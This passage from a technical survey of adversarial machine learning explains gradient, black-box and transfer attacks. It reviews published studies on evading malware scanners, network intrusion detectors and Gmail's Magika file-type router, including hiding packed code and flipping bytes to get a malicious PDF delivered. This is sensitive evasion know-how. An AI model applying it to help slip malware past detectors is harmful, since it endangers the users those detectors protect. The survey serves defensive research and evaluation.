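| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

FGSM and PGD are almost equally effective for tiny changes to the input, because the slope barely varies over such a short distance. At ε = 0.15, a tester who used only FGSM would measure nearly twice the accuracy that the network has under PGD.

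PGD can still stop at a minor peak in the loss, so attackers often run it from several random points within the limit and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence covered only the networks and images they tried, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

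### Measuring the size of a change

The methods above limit the largest change to any one feature, which researchers call the L∞ distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents attacks that use this measure and two other common ones. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of features that changed by any amount.

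The toy detector shows how much these measures can differ for the same result. The attacker has to lower the score by 0.6, and could do so by moving every feature slightly or a few features a long way. In the second row, each feature can move by at most 1.

| Change that lowers the score by 0.6 | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all 1,000 features by 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 1,000 |
| Move 60 features by 1 | 1 | 7.7 | 60 |

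A limit of 0.1 on L∞ lets an attacker change every feature by up to 0.1, while a limit of 100 on L0 lets the attacker change up to 100 features by any amount. The choice of norm also determines how a gradient attack changes the input. Under L2, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its slope, while under L0 the attacker concentrates on the features with the most effect.

A model that withstands one kind of change may fail under another. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks behaved differently under L0 and L∞ attacks, and warned that testing only with L∞ attacks could miss weaknesses. None of the three measures fully captures what a person would notice in an image. For a spam filter or malware scanner, L0 is often the most natural measure, because an attacker adds or removes whole words or file properties.

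### Finding the smallest change

FGSM and PGD search for the most damaging input within a set limit, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label. For a weighted sum, the smallest L∞ change is the score's distance from the boundary divided by the total size of the weights. In the toy example, this is 0.6/10 = 0.06 per feature. DeepFool, an early method, treats a network as if it were linear, calculates the shortest route to the boundary, moves there, and repeats until the label changes.

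Carlini and Wagner turned the problem into a single quantity to minimise:

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

Here δ is the change to the image, and f measures how far the model is from giving the label the attacker wants. It equals the highest score of any other label minus the score of the wanted label, or zero once the wanted label has the highest score. After that, the search can improve only by making δ smaller. The constant c balances the two goals. The image barely changes and never gets the wanted label if c is too small, while too large a c makes the change bigger than necessary. The attack tries different values of c, halving the range each time, to find the smallest one that works.

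Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the worst found changes about three times as large as the best. Versions that used the model's probabilities did badly because a confident model's probabilities barely respond to small changes. The slope was about 0.000001 at the original image and 0.5 near the misleading one, so a constant large enough to start the search was far too large later on. Using the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities avoided this problem. In one extreme case, the attack fooled a large image network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

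The smallest change that fools the model on each input shows a defender how the model performs under any limit on the size of changes. If five inputs need changes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30, the model withstands attacks on two of them at a limit of 0.10 and on one at 0.20. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build whole robustness curves this way. Each measured change is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller one.

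### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who cannot see the weights cannot compute the gradient, but may still be able to infer from the detector's answers which way to change the input. If the detector returns scores, random search is enough. The attacker changes a randomly chosen feature, sends the result, and keeps the change if the score falls. On the toy detector, a change of 0.1 either lowers or raises the score by 0.001, and if the score rises, the attacker moves that feature the other way. Each query therefore lets the attacker lower the score by 0.001, so the attack takes about 600 queries.

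Features interact in a neural network, so progress is less regular. Measuring the full gradient would take one query per feature plus one for the starting score. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 3,073 queries, or about 61,000 over a 20-step attack. Random search usually needs fewer queries because it doesn't need the whole gradient and can change many neighbouring pixels together.

When the detector returns only labels, the attacker starts from an input that it already accepts, however different that input is from the harmful one. Starting from the harmful input would reveal nothing, because the detector would still block it after any small change. The attacker then tests the midpoint between the two inputs and keeps halving the interval that contains the decision boundary. Ten queries locate a point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Small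 changes at that point do flip the label, so the attacker can work out which way the boundary runs, move along it toward the harmful input, and repeat the process.

Each answer now gives at most one bit of information. Learning the signs of all 1,000 weights in the toy model would therefore take at least 1,000 queries, and if the boundary is curved, the attacker must measure again at every stop. Twenty stops would take 20,000 queries. Testing 300 random directions at each stop instead would reduce the total to about 6,000 but make the steps less accurate. The method also assumes that a blend of two valid inputs is itself valid, which is true of images but rarely of programs.

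The attacker can avoid most or all of these queries by training a surrogate model and running a gradient attack on it. This also helps against models with no usable gradient, such as random forests. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is above 0.5. A tiny change to the input usually leaves every test result the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

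| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries to the toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | The weights | None |
| Random search | Scores | About 600 |
| Boundary walk | Labels, and one accepted input | Thousands |
| Surrogate model | Similar data, and sometimes labels from the target | None, or one for each label |

These counts are calculated for one simple model, so they are better for comparing the effort different attacks take than for estimating the effort of attacking a real product. Scionis and colleagues use budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 "queries", but by this they mean forward and backward passes through a model that the tester controls. Those figures measure computation with white-box access, so they don't show how many requests an outsider would have to send.

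### Why an input built on one model fools another

Suppose the attacker's surrogate for the toy detector has the correct sign for 90% of the weights. Changing every feature by 0.1 to lower the surrogate's score moves 900 features in the direction that also lowers the target's score and 100 in the direction that raises it. The target's score falls by 0.8, which is enough to evade detection. If only 70% of the signs are correct, the score falls by 0.4 and the attack fails. The surrogate can therefore differ from the target, as long as enough of its weights have the same sign.

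Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general version of this calculation. For a small change with an L2 limit of ε, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

ε × size of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A target with a small gradient is harder to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of that surrogate that the target does not share.

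The experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s and Android malware. The attacker knew which features the target used but sent it no queries, and trained the surrogate on separate data. Simpler surrogates, which training had kept smooth, generally produced inputs that transferred better to the target. On the digits, this held even when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data. Simpler targets were also harder to fool than complex ones of the same type. Knowing the features is a significant advantage that an outsider attacking a commercial malware scanner may not have.

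An input is also more likely to fool the target if it goes well past the surrogate's boundary. An input changed as little as possible lands only just past that boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly further away. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible.

Separately trained models can make the same mistakes because they learn similar things from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead a neural network, then tested a weighted-sum classifier on the same images. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has learned, chose the same wrong digit as the neural network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

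Attacks fail to transfer between models that have learned to rely on different things. Mądry and colleagues trained a photograph classifier on manipulated images, and it labelled 87.3% of unmodified test photographs correctly. PGD inputs built on a copy of the network that had ordinary training reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 86.0%. Inputs built on another copy, trained on manipulated images, reduced it to 64.2%, and a seven-step PGD attack on the classifier itself reduced it to 50.0%. A tester who used only the ordinary copy would have concluded that attacks barely affected the classifier.

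How well an attack transfers between models also depends on how changes to the input are measured. In the digit experiment, inputs built on other models easily fooled random forests under an L2 limit. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Changes spread over nearly every pixel are likely to cross such a threshold in each tree. On the malware data, the attacker could add only a few features, and most trees did not use them, so random forests were much harder to fool.

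### When one step transfers better than ten

A more thorough attack on the surrogate can work less well on the target. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest that used 30 features to distinguish malicious Windows programs from harmless ones. Their surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs. One-step FGSM had a 52.9% success rate against the forest, compared with 45.2% for ten-step PGD.

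Those are each method's best results, and they came at different limits. At the limit where FGSM reached 52.9%, PGD reached 43.7%. These error rates count all of the forest's mistakes, including harmless files flagged as malicious and the roughly 12% of files it got wrong without any attack. At that limit, the share of malicious files the forest caught fell from 89.3% to 47.5% under FGSM and to 56.4% under PGD.

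Alevcan and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting by PGD, meaning that it adapts to peculiarities of the surrogate that the forest does not share. This fits the finding of Demontis and colleagues that attacks transfer badly from unstable surrogates, but the numbers in the Alevcan paper don't support it well. If PGD had overfitted, it should have fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did. The paper reports a transfer score, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Working backwards from those scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every limit, although the paper also says that surrogate success rose with the limit.

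A simpler possible explanation is that FGSM made larger changes. It moves every feature by the full amount, while PGD can finish with some features inside their limits. At the limit in question, PGD's changes were about 22% smaller in L2 distance. A forest responds when a feature crosses a threshold, so larger changes may have been enough to give FGSM its advantage. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 distance would help to separate the two explanations. The study covers one pair of models and altered only the measured features, without building files that would run. Its result is a good reason to try both attacks in a transfer test, but not to assume that a single step is generally better.

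### Why do such inputs exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, and even a weighted sum fails when it has enough features. They attributed this behavior partly to designers, who make networks this way so that they are easier to train. Researchers had earlier suggested that networks were vulnerable because they were complex, with boundaries so irregular that they left small pockets of error close to ordinary images.

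Several observations support this linear explanation. FGSM, which assumes a constant slope, works on many models. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range as they moved an image further in the FGSM direction, which would be surprising if errors occurred only in tiny, isolated regions. The RBF network, which is much less linear, still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Carlini and Wagner found that the wrong label's raw score rose almost linearly from an original image to its misleading version.

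Other evidence contradicts the strict version. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the strict version requires the original and altered images to lie within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated where the pieces begin and end, and found that the path to an FGSM image crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. A weaker version could still hold, because many short pieces with similar slopes can add up to a nearly straight line. The results of Hummel and colleagues suggest that this approximation gets worse as ε grows, since one step did almost as well as 20 at ε = 0.02 but much worse at 0.15.

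The linear explanation may describe how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that point in such unhelpful directions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes that the answer lies in the angle of the boundary. If one feature separates two classes well and a second is almost constant in the training data, a model can give the second feature a large weight without making more training errors. This tilts the boundary until it passes very close to the data, so an attacker can cross it with a small change to the second feature. This account fits the finding that simpler, smoother models were harder to fool, because the training methods that produce them penalise large weights.

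In a third explanation, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that the misleading patterns in images help to predict the label, even though people don't notice them. They altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, labeled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the patterns that the attack added must have carried real information about the classes. This also explains transfer, since models trained on similar data would find the same patterns.

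These explanations are partly compatible, since a model could learn real but fragile patterns, give them large weights, and add them up almost linearly. The experiments on real patterns are the strongest evidence against the idea that misleading inputs are only random flaws in one network. However, those experiments used images, and a malware scanner may have other weaknesses, such as a feature that attackers can change freely.

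### Why text is harder to search than pixels

Gradient attacks need inputs that can be changed by small amounts, as pixels can. A pixel normally has 256 possible values, so an attacker can treat brightness as continuous, compute the ideal change, and round it. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding sometimes weakened their smallest changes, but adjusting one pixel value at a time always restored the attack's effect.

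Words can't be rounded in the same way. A language model represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient leads to a point between words, and the nearest real word may have a very different effect. HotFlip, an early text attack, instead uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible substitution would raise the loss, then tries the most promising ones.

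The number of combinations also grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 200,000 ways to replace one word in a 20-word message and about 19 billion ways to replace two. Most of them turn the message into nonsense or change what it asks for. No simple measure of distance from the original identifies the rest, because changing one letter can alter the meaning completely and rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. A misspelling can also have unexpected effects, because the model may split the altered word into different fragments.

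A text filter can still be vulnerable even if messages that fool it are harder to find. Hummel and colleagues also trained a text-message spam filter and altered a few spam messages with misspellings, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the messages they show got past the filter. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of input, but they chose the text changes in advance, while their image attacks used the network's gradient. The comparison therefore can't show whether the text attacks failed because the input was text or because the search was less thorough. A spammer also doesn't have to keep the change small, and can rewrite the entire message as long as it still persuades the reader.

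## What changes when the manipulated file or traffic must still work?

An attack on an image can change each pixel separately, because any list of valid pixel values is still an image, but the features of a file or a network connection depend on each other. Suppose a traffic detector uses the average packet size in a connection and the size of the largest packet, which start at 480 and 700 bytes. A gradient attack might raise the average to 600 and lower the maximum to 500. These values could fool the model, but no real connection has them, because the average can't exceed the largest packet. Some other combinations are possible but useless to the attacker. Removing a malicious phone app's permission to send text messages may make it look harmless, but the app can then no longer run up charges by sending them.

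The feature space is the set of possible values for the numbers a model computes from an input, and the problem space is the set of real files, packets or pages. An attacker who finds feature values that fool the model still has to build a real input that produces them. For software, there is usually no formula for doing this, because different programs can have the same features, some combinations of features match no program, and feature extraction has no gradient leading back to the code.

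### What a working attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe four constraints on attacks that alter real objects:

- The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically. Adding code to a program may be easy, for example, while removing any would break it.
- The altered file must keep the behaviour that matters. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the framework defines this by a set of tests on which both versions must give the same results.
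- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive preprocessing, such as a step that strips unused code from a program before the model examines it.

Some published attacks fail on the last point. Pierazzi and colleagues note that one earlier Android attack only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. A defender could undo it by deleting permissions that the code never uses.

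Meeting the constraints also changes features that the attacker didn't choose, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, adding a call to a mapping service may require a library, valid settings and a web address, each of which the model may use as a feature. The altered file has the features x + δ + η, where x is the original list of features, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. The attacker usually can't calculate η exactly in advance because it depends on what the file already contains. The side effects may move the model's score in either direction.

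Suppose a malicious file scores 1.0 above a scanner's threshold, and each harmless addition lowers the score by 0.6. Two additions would put the file 0.2 below the threshold. But if each addition also has side effects that raise the score by 0.2, it lowers the score by only 0.4 overall, and the attacker needs three additions. If the side effects raised the score by 0.6 or more, no number of additions would be enough.

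Feature-space attacks are still useful to a defender. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive file can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model. If a defender can show that there is no such change, then no file can evade the model, provided that the permitted changes include everything real edits can do. But a change that fools the model guarantees an evasive file only if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, without side effects, which attackers can do with pixels but rarely with programs.

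### Starting from the gradient or from the edits

A gradient-driven search uses the model's gradients to find the feature changes that would lower the score most, then looks for edits that produce them. A problem-driven search edits the file directly, checks the detector's output, and builds on the edits that help. Many problem-driven searches use genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful attempts.

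Following the gradient and testing edits on the real file can lead to different choices. Suppose the attacker of the toy file can also make a second kind of addition, which targets a feature worth only 0.55 but has no side effects. An attacker who follows the gradient chooses the first kind, at 0.6 each, and needs three. An attacker who tries both on the real file finds that the second kind lowers the score more and that two are enough.

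A gradient-driven search needs the model or a surrogate, plus a rough guide to which edits produce which features. A problem-driven search can work without that guide, but every attempt requires a new file and usually another query. Some attacks combine the two methods. Pierazzi and colleagues follow the gradient, but first estimate the side effects of each piece of code by inserting it into a nearly empty app and recording every feature that changes.

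### An Android scanner

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up weights for features such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version that spreads the weights more evenly to make it harder to evade, a defense used earlier in spam filters. Their data included about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Before any manipulation, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, or 69%.

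The attack added code from harmless apps to the malicious ones and kept that code from running, so the malicious apps would behave as before. The attacker knew everything about the model. For both versions of the detector, every altered app that the researchers managed to build evaded detection. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which their code-editing software crashed. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter.

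Sec-SVM's more even weights forced the attacker to change more features, but this made evasion only slightly harder, because a single piece of borrowed code can add many features at once. The apps altered to evade Sec-SVM were similar in size and other general statistics to those altered to evade DREBIN. Counting changed features, as the L0 measure does, therefore made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was.

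The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a check that would reveal serious damage but not every fault. They relied on the design of the edits, rather than on tests of each app, to preserve the malicious behaviour. Both detectors used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A detector that observed the apps as they ran would have had other evidence.

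### The 2020 evasion competition

Microsoft's Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition had independent attackers, and the organisers ran the files to check their behaviour. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition from the winning defenders' point of view. Each defence had to detect at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and respond within five seconds.

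Five attackers tried to get 50 malicious Windows programs past three defences. They knew nothing about how the defences worked and learned only whether each file was flagged as malicious. They could alter the files however they liked, up to a size limit, but an altered file counted only if it still behaved like the original.

| Defence | Share of working evasive files that got past it |
|---|---|
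| PEberus (Quiring and colleagues) | 23% |
| needforspeed | 58% |
| Baseline supplied by the organisers | 94% |

The organisers checked a file's behaviour only after it had evaded at least one defence, so these percentages don't include attempts that failed against all three. The percentages are useful for ranking the defences, but they are not robust detection rates. One team, needforspeed, got a working version of all 50 programs past PEberus, so PEberus's robust detection rate on those programs would be zero.

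Simple weaknesses decided the result. Windows programs contain areas they never use when they run, such as gaps between sections and extra data at the end. A scanner that reads these areas can mistake a malicious file for a harmless one if an attacker fills them with harmless content. This resembles an insertion attack on a network detector, because the scanner reads data that the computer ignores. The baseline used a model called Ember. Quiring and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding many pieces of text from a harmless Windows file was enough to evade Ember.

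PEberus looked for filled gaps, duplicated sections and unusually large amounts of data at the end of the file. It ignored header details that are easy to fake, such as the program's creation date. One attacker used genetic programming to add harmless content and got nothing past PEberus. Another added self-issued digital signatures, which worked for 18% of the files.

The team that beat PEberus encoded the malicious code and hid it inside another program, which unpacked it when run. PEberus used only static analysis, partly because of the five-second limit, so it could not read the hidden code. This also avoids the problem of side effects on individual features, since the attacker doesn't need to offset the features of code the scanner can't read.

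Needforspeed sent only 741 queries because it had first tested its files on its own models. Quiring and colleagues observe that most of the attackers seem to have relied on malware expertise and given little attention to how the models learned. The competition is therefore good evidence of how static scanners handle disguised files, but weaker evidence of how they would withstand an opponent who also attacked the models systematically.

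### Do constraints protect network detectors?

Someone attacking a network detector controls only one side of the connection. Many detectors summarise each connection with features such as its duration, the number of bytes sent in each direction and the gaps between packets. An attacker can delay a packet or send an extra one, but can't directly control how quickly the target replies.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, tested whether restrictions like these protect a model, using two public collections of connection records, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Their software first learned which feature values occur together, such as which services use TCP, and then made only changes that fitted those patterns. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attacks reached misclassification rates above 95%. In one example run, the attack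 changed about four features per record. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the constraints did not make the models robust.

In another test, the attacker could not change certain randomly chosen features. The attack's success rate began to fall when the attacker could change only about 12 of the 41 features in NSL-KDD. With five changeable features, it was still just under 50%.

This is good evidence that a model needs more protection than consistency rules, but a consistent record may no longer describe the original attack. If the software chose a TCP-only service for a record of UDP traffic (another protocol), it switched the record to TCP and set any features that no longer applied to zero. The new record was valid, but an attack on a UDP service might not work after that change. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that checking attack behaviour is difficult and offer the test with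 random restrictions as a substitute.

Real attackers can usually change the timing and size of what they send, not a random set of features. They will do better than the random test suggests if the model relies heavily on timing and size, and worse if it gives them little weight. The models were also weak to begin with. In the example run, the model classified 2,532 of 6,416 unaltered attack records (39%) as harmless.

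In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) altered 12,828 malicious NSL-KDD records, changing only features they thought an attacker could influence, and tested the results on 11 models. On average, the models classified 37% of the original records as normal, compared with between 57% and 66% of those altered by three optimised searches and 58% of those altered randomly.

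The results behind these averages vary widely. One search got 99.99% of its altered records past one model. But another model, which uses gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), missed only 1% of the records altered by the same search, compared with 32% of the originals. An attacker who doesn't know which model a network uses could therefore make an attack easier to detect.

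Alhajjar and colleagues did not build any packets. They allowed the number of bytes sent to increase, for example, because an attacker could insert empty packets. But extra packets could also change other features, such as the connection's duration, and the researchers did not measure those side effects. Their study shows that misleading records exist. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that this is necessary but not sufficient for a working attack.

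### Are attacks on network detectors impractical?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that there is a wide gap between this research and real networks. Their main objection is that an outsider has no way to write values into a detector's list of features. Outsiders also don't normally know which features it uses, and they can't query it for answers, because its alerts go to the defender's staff. Careless changes to packet headers cause the receiving computer to discard the packets, while changes to the contents can remove the attack itself.

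They do identify three more practical approaches, each of which has a catch:

- An attacker can change traffic blindly, but this may make it easier to detect.
- An attacker can try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these also vary with network load and hardware.
- An attacker can train a surrogate model on similar traffic, but the study they examine assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

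They nevertheless accept that such attacks "could potentially be lethal" to these detectors.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining makes an attacker's knowledge out of date. They retrained three kinds of model daily and attacked them using gradients from the first day. The attacks greatly reduced accuracy on that day, but accuracy recovered to over 90% after one retraining. The experiment gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's model and direct control of the features, which are the very assumptions they call impractical. They justify this as a test against the strongest attacker. But the attacker used old gradients and did not design changes to work on later versions of the model, so a stronger attack on a retrained detector was possible. The test also covered only three days.

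Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, agree that altering feature lists is impractical, so they altered real traffic. Their attacker could change packet timing and add packets, within limits on the extra traffic and delay, but never saw the target model or its outputs. The method used a surrogate model to find a misleading feature list, then searched for traffic changes that came close to producing it.

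The main target was Kitsune, a neural-network detector that flags unusual traffic. The table shows the share of originally detected malicious traffic that got past it after the changes. In the last column, the attacker knew none of Kitsune's features and used other common traffic features instead.

| Type of attack traffic | Attacker knows the features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
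| Botnet scanning for devices | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing (sending odd inputs to find faults) | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| Flood using the SSDP protocol | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
| Flood from many computers (DDoS) | 56% | 33% |

Han and colleagues then replayed the original and altered traffic in simulated networks to check that the attacks still worked. The botnet's scan, for instance, still had to find the same eight open devices. Every attack had the same final effect as before, although some became slower and the floods used less bandwidth, within the limits set in advance. This result matters because elShehaby and Matrawy claim that existing attacks on real traffic lack such checks.

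These results make "impractical" too strong a word for attacks on this kind of detector. An attacker without query access or knowledge of the features still got at least a third of the detected traffic past Kitsune in every test. But the objection about unknown features has some force, since the success rate for port scans fell from 98% to 36% when the attacker didn't know them. Blind changes were as unreliable as elShehaby and Matrawy suggest. On the botnet traffic, random delays evaded Kitsune 63% of the time, while randomly duplicating packets worked only 0.2% of the time.

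Kitsune was also an unusually easy target. When Han and colleagues gave the same neural network summaries of whole connections instead of its usual packet-level features, evasion on the botnet traffic fell from 99% to 39%. None of the detectors inspected the contents of packets, so the study provides little evidence about attacks that depend on particular content, such as malicious database commands. The researchers also altered recorded traffic offline and then replayed it, whereas an attacker in a live exchange would have to make the changes while the target's replies were still arriving.

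## What happens when several detectors inspect the same input?

An attack that fools one detector may still fail, because few organisations rely on a single one. A mail service might compare attachments with written signatures, pass the rest to a learned model, and run the most doubtful ones in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no damage. Some organisations now also use a language model to read the file and write a verdict. The fast checks run first because they can settle the easy cases and leave fewer files for the slow ones. How much each extra stage helps depends on whether the stages make the same mistakes and on what each stage can decide.

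### When misses multiply and when they add

Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of harmful inputs, all three inspect every input, and any of them can block it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or one harmful input in 1,000. If the same inputs defeat all three, together they miss 10%, and the second and third detectors catch nothing that the first missed.

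A small shared weakness is enough to lose most of the benefit of using several detectors. Suppose a chain has three stages, and 50 of every 1,000 harmful files hide their code in a way that none of the stages can read. Each stage also misses 50 of the other 950 independently, so it misses 10% overall. On average, fewer than one of the 950 gets past all three stages, but all 50 hidden files do. The chain therefore misses about 5%, which is 50 times the rate if all errors were independent. Attackers make this worse because they keep only the inputs that get past every stage, so errors that look independent on ordinary malware may not be independent under attack.

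If any stage can clear an input and end the inspection, adding stages can make the chain miss more harmful inputs. If each of three stages wrongly clears 10% of the harmful inputs it receives, the chain catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% and misses 27.1%, compared with 10% for one stage alone. Designers still let stages clear inputs because it saves time and reduces false alarms. If any stage can block an input instead, three stages that each independently flag 1% of harmless inputs will together flag nearly 3%.

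An early stage may also choose which later stage inspects the input, so an attacker can avoid a good detector by getting the input sent to a worse one. Suppose a PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs, while a scanner for Windows programs catches 5% of them. If an attacker can get 90% of malicious PDFs sent to the Windows scanner, the system catches 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14% of them.

### Gmail's file-type router

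In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in Gmail. Gmail first compares attachments with signatures, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a suitable scanner. Magika, a small open-source neural network from Google, is one of the tools that identify the type. It reads only the first 512 bytes of a file, 512 from the middle and the last 512. By Google's figures, its accuracy allowed specialised scanners to check 11% more files. Its developers never claimed that it would withstand manipulation.

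The attackers had white-box access because the public version of Magika had the same weights as the one in Gmail. They used the gradient to choose which bytes to change, much as HotFlip does with words. In a preliminary test on 1,130 files, changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. This test did not account for whether the altered files still worked.

The team then changed only bytes that a file can lose without harm, such as those in comments. On seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

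Those percentages measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. The team tested the whole system with a single malicious PDF. Gmail's written rules block any attachment whose name ends in .exe and appear to send anything ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigns, so the team had to remove the extension. It also altered the file to mislead older type-detection tools and chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect.

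Gmail delivered the file to a second account that the team controlled. The PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, which has its own way of identifying file types, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first. One delivery proves that the route existed, but not how often it would work. Nasr and colleagues say that Gmail would have caught the file without the byte changes, but they don't report testing the same PDF with only its extension removed. That test would have isolated the effect of fooling Magika.

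### A secret key for the router

Retraining Magika's network from a different random start to give Gmail a private version was not enough to stop attacks. An attacker with one surrogate model still succeeded 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, and did better with more surrogates. Keeping secret which parts of the file the model reads also failed, because an attacker who trained many surrogates on different guesses could raise the success rate above 90%.

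The defence Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. Full encryption would make every file look like random noise, leaving the model nothing to learn from. After one round, the model can still recognise file types, but the effect of changing a byte depends on the key, so an attacker without the key can't work out which changes will help.

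In the test of this defence, the attacker trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Nasr and colleagues report that a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

The paper lists several limits of the defence. It doesn't help if the attacker obtains the key, and an attacker who can send a very large number of queries may still get past it. Attacks built on unrelated models might also transfer, and changing enough bytes at random can cause errors. Fifty bytes is also not much of an obstacle, because most common formats have more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning of the file that nobody looks at.

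This kind of key is close to the small, replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep. But it is harder to replace than a password, because the model was trained on files scrambled with that key and would have to be retrained for a new one.

### A Windows scanner in three stages

Antivirus companies rarely publish how the parts of their products fit together, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built their own detector, OBELISK, for *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). It has 236 public signatures for known malware and a list of known harmless files. Files that match neither go to a learned model that uses static analysis. The last stage runs the program in an emulator that imitates Windows, and a neural network judges the record of what the program did.

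The team compared two ways of connecting the stages. In the standard system, the static model can block a file but can't clear one, so every file it doesn't block goes to the emulator. In the filtered systems, the static model can also clear files it scores as very unlikely to be malware, so only the uncertain ones go to the emulator. The most heavily filtered systems cleared any file to which the static model gave a malware probability of about 3.7% or less.

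| Stage | Time per file | Contribution on ordinary files | Contribution under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Hundredths of a second | Correctly labelled about 13% of all files, with almost no false alarms | In the standard system, stopped about 75% of attacks by attackers who didn't know the signatures, and 25% by those who did |
| Static model | About 0.26 seconds | Settled about 80% of files in the filtered systems | Let attackers through the whole system if it could clear too many files |
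| Emulator and neural network | About 8.1 seconds | Made about 47% of the standard system's correct decisions, mostly on harmless files | Helped only if the network had trained on all the available records |

Without attacks, filtering seems clearly better. The filtered systems were about ten times faster than the standard system, which took more than four seconds per file on average because nearly every harmless program had to go through the emulator. The system that was quickest to train still caught about 96% of malware, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Sending more files to the emulator lowered the detection rate, because its network was less accurate than the static model.

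The attacks reversed the ranking, and the standard system was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker. The team added unused material, such as sections copied from harmless software, to 700 malicious programs and counted a program as missed if any altered version got through. In the most heavily filtered system, an attacker only had to push the static model's score below the clearing threshold to keep the file from reaching the emulator. The last stage rarely made a difference for files that did reach it, because that system's network had trained on only 3,373 records instead of 67,611.

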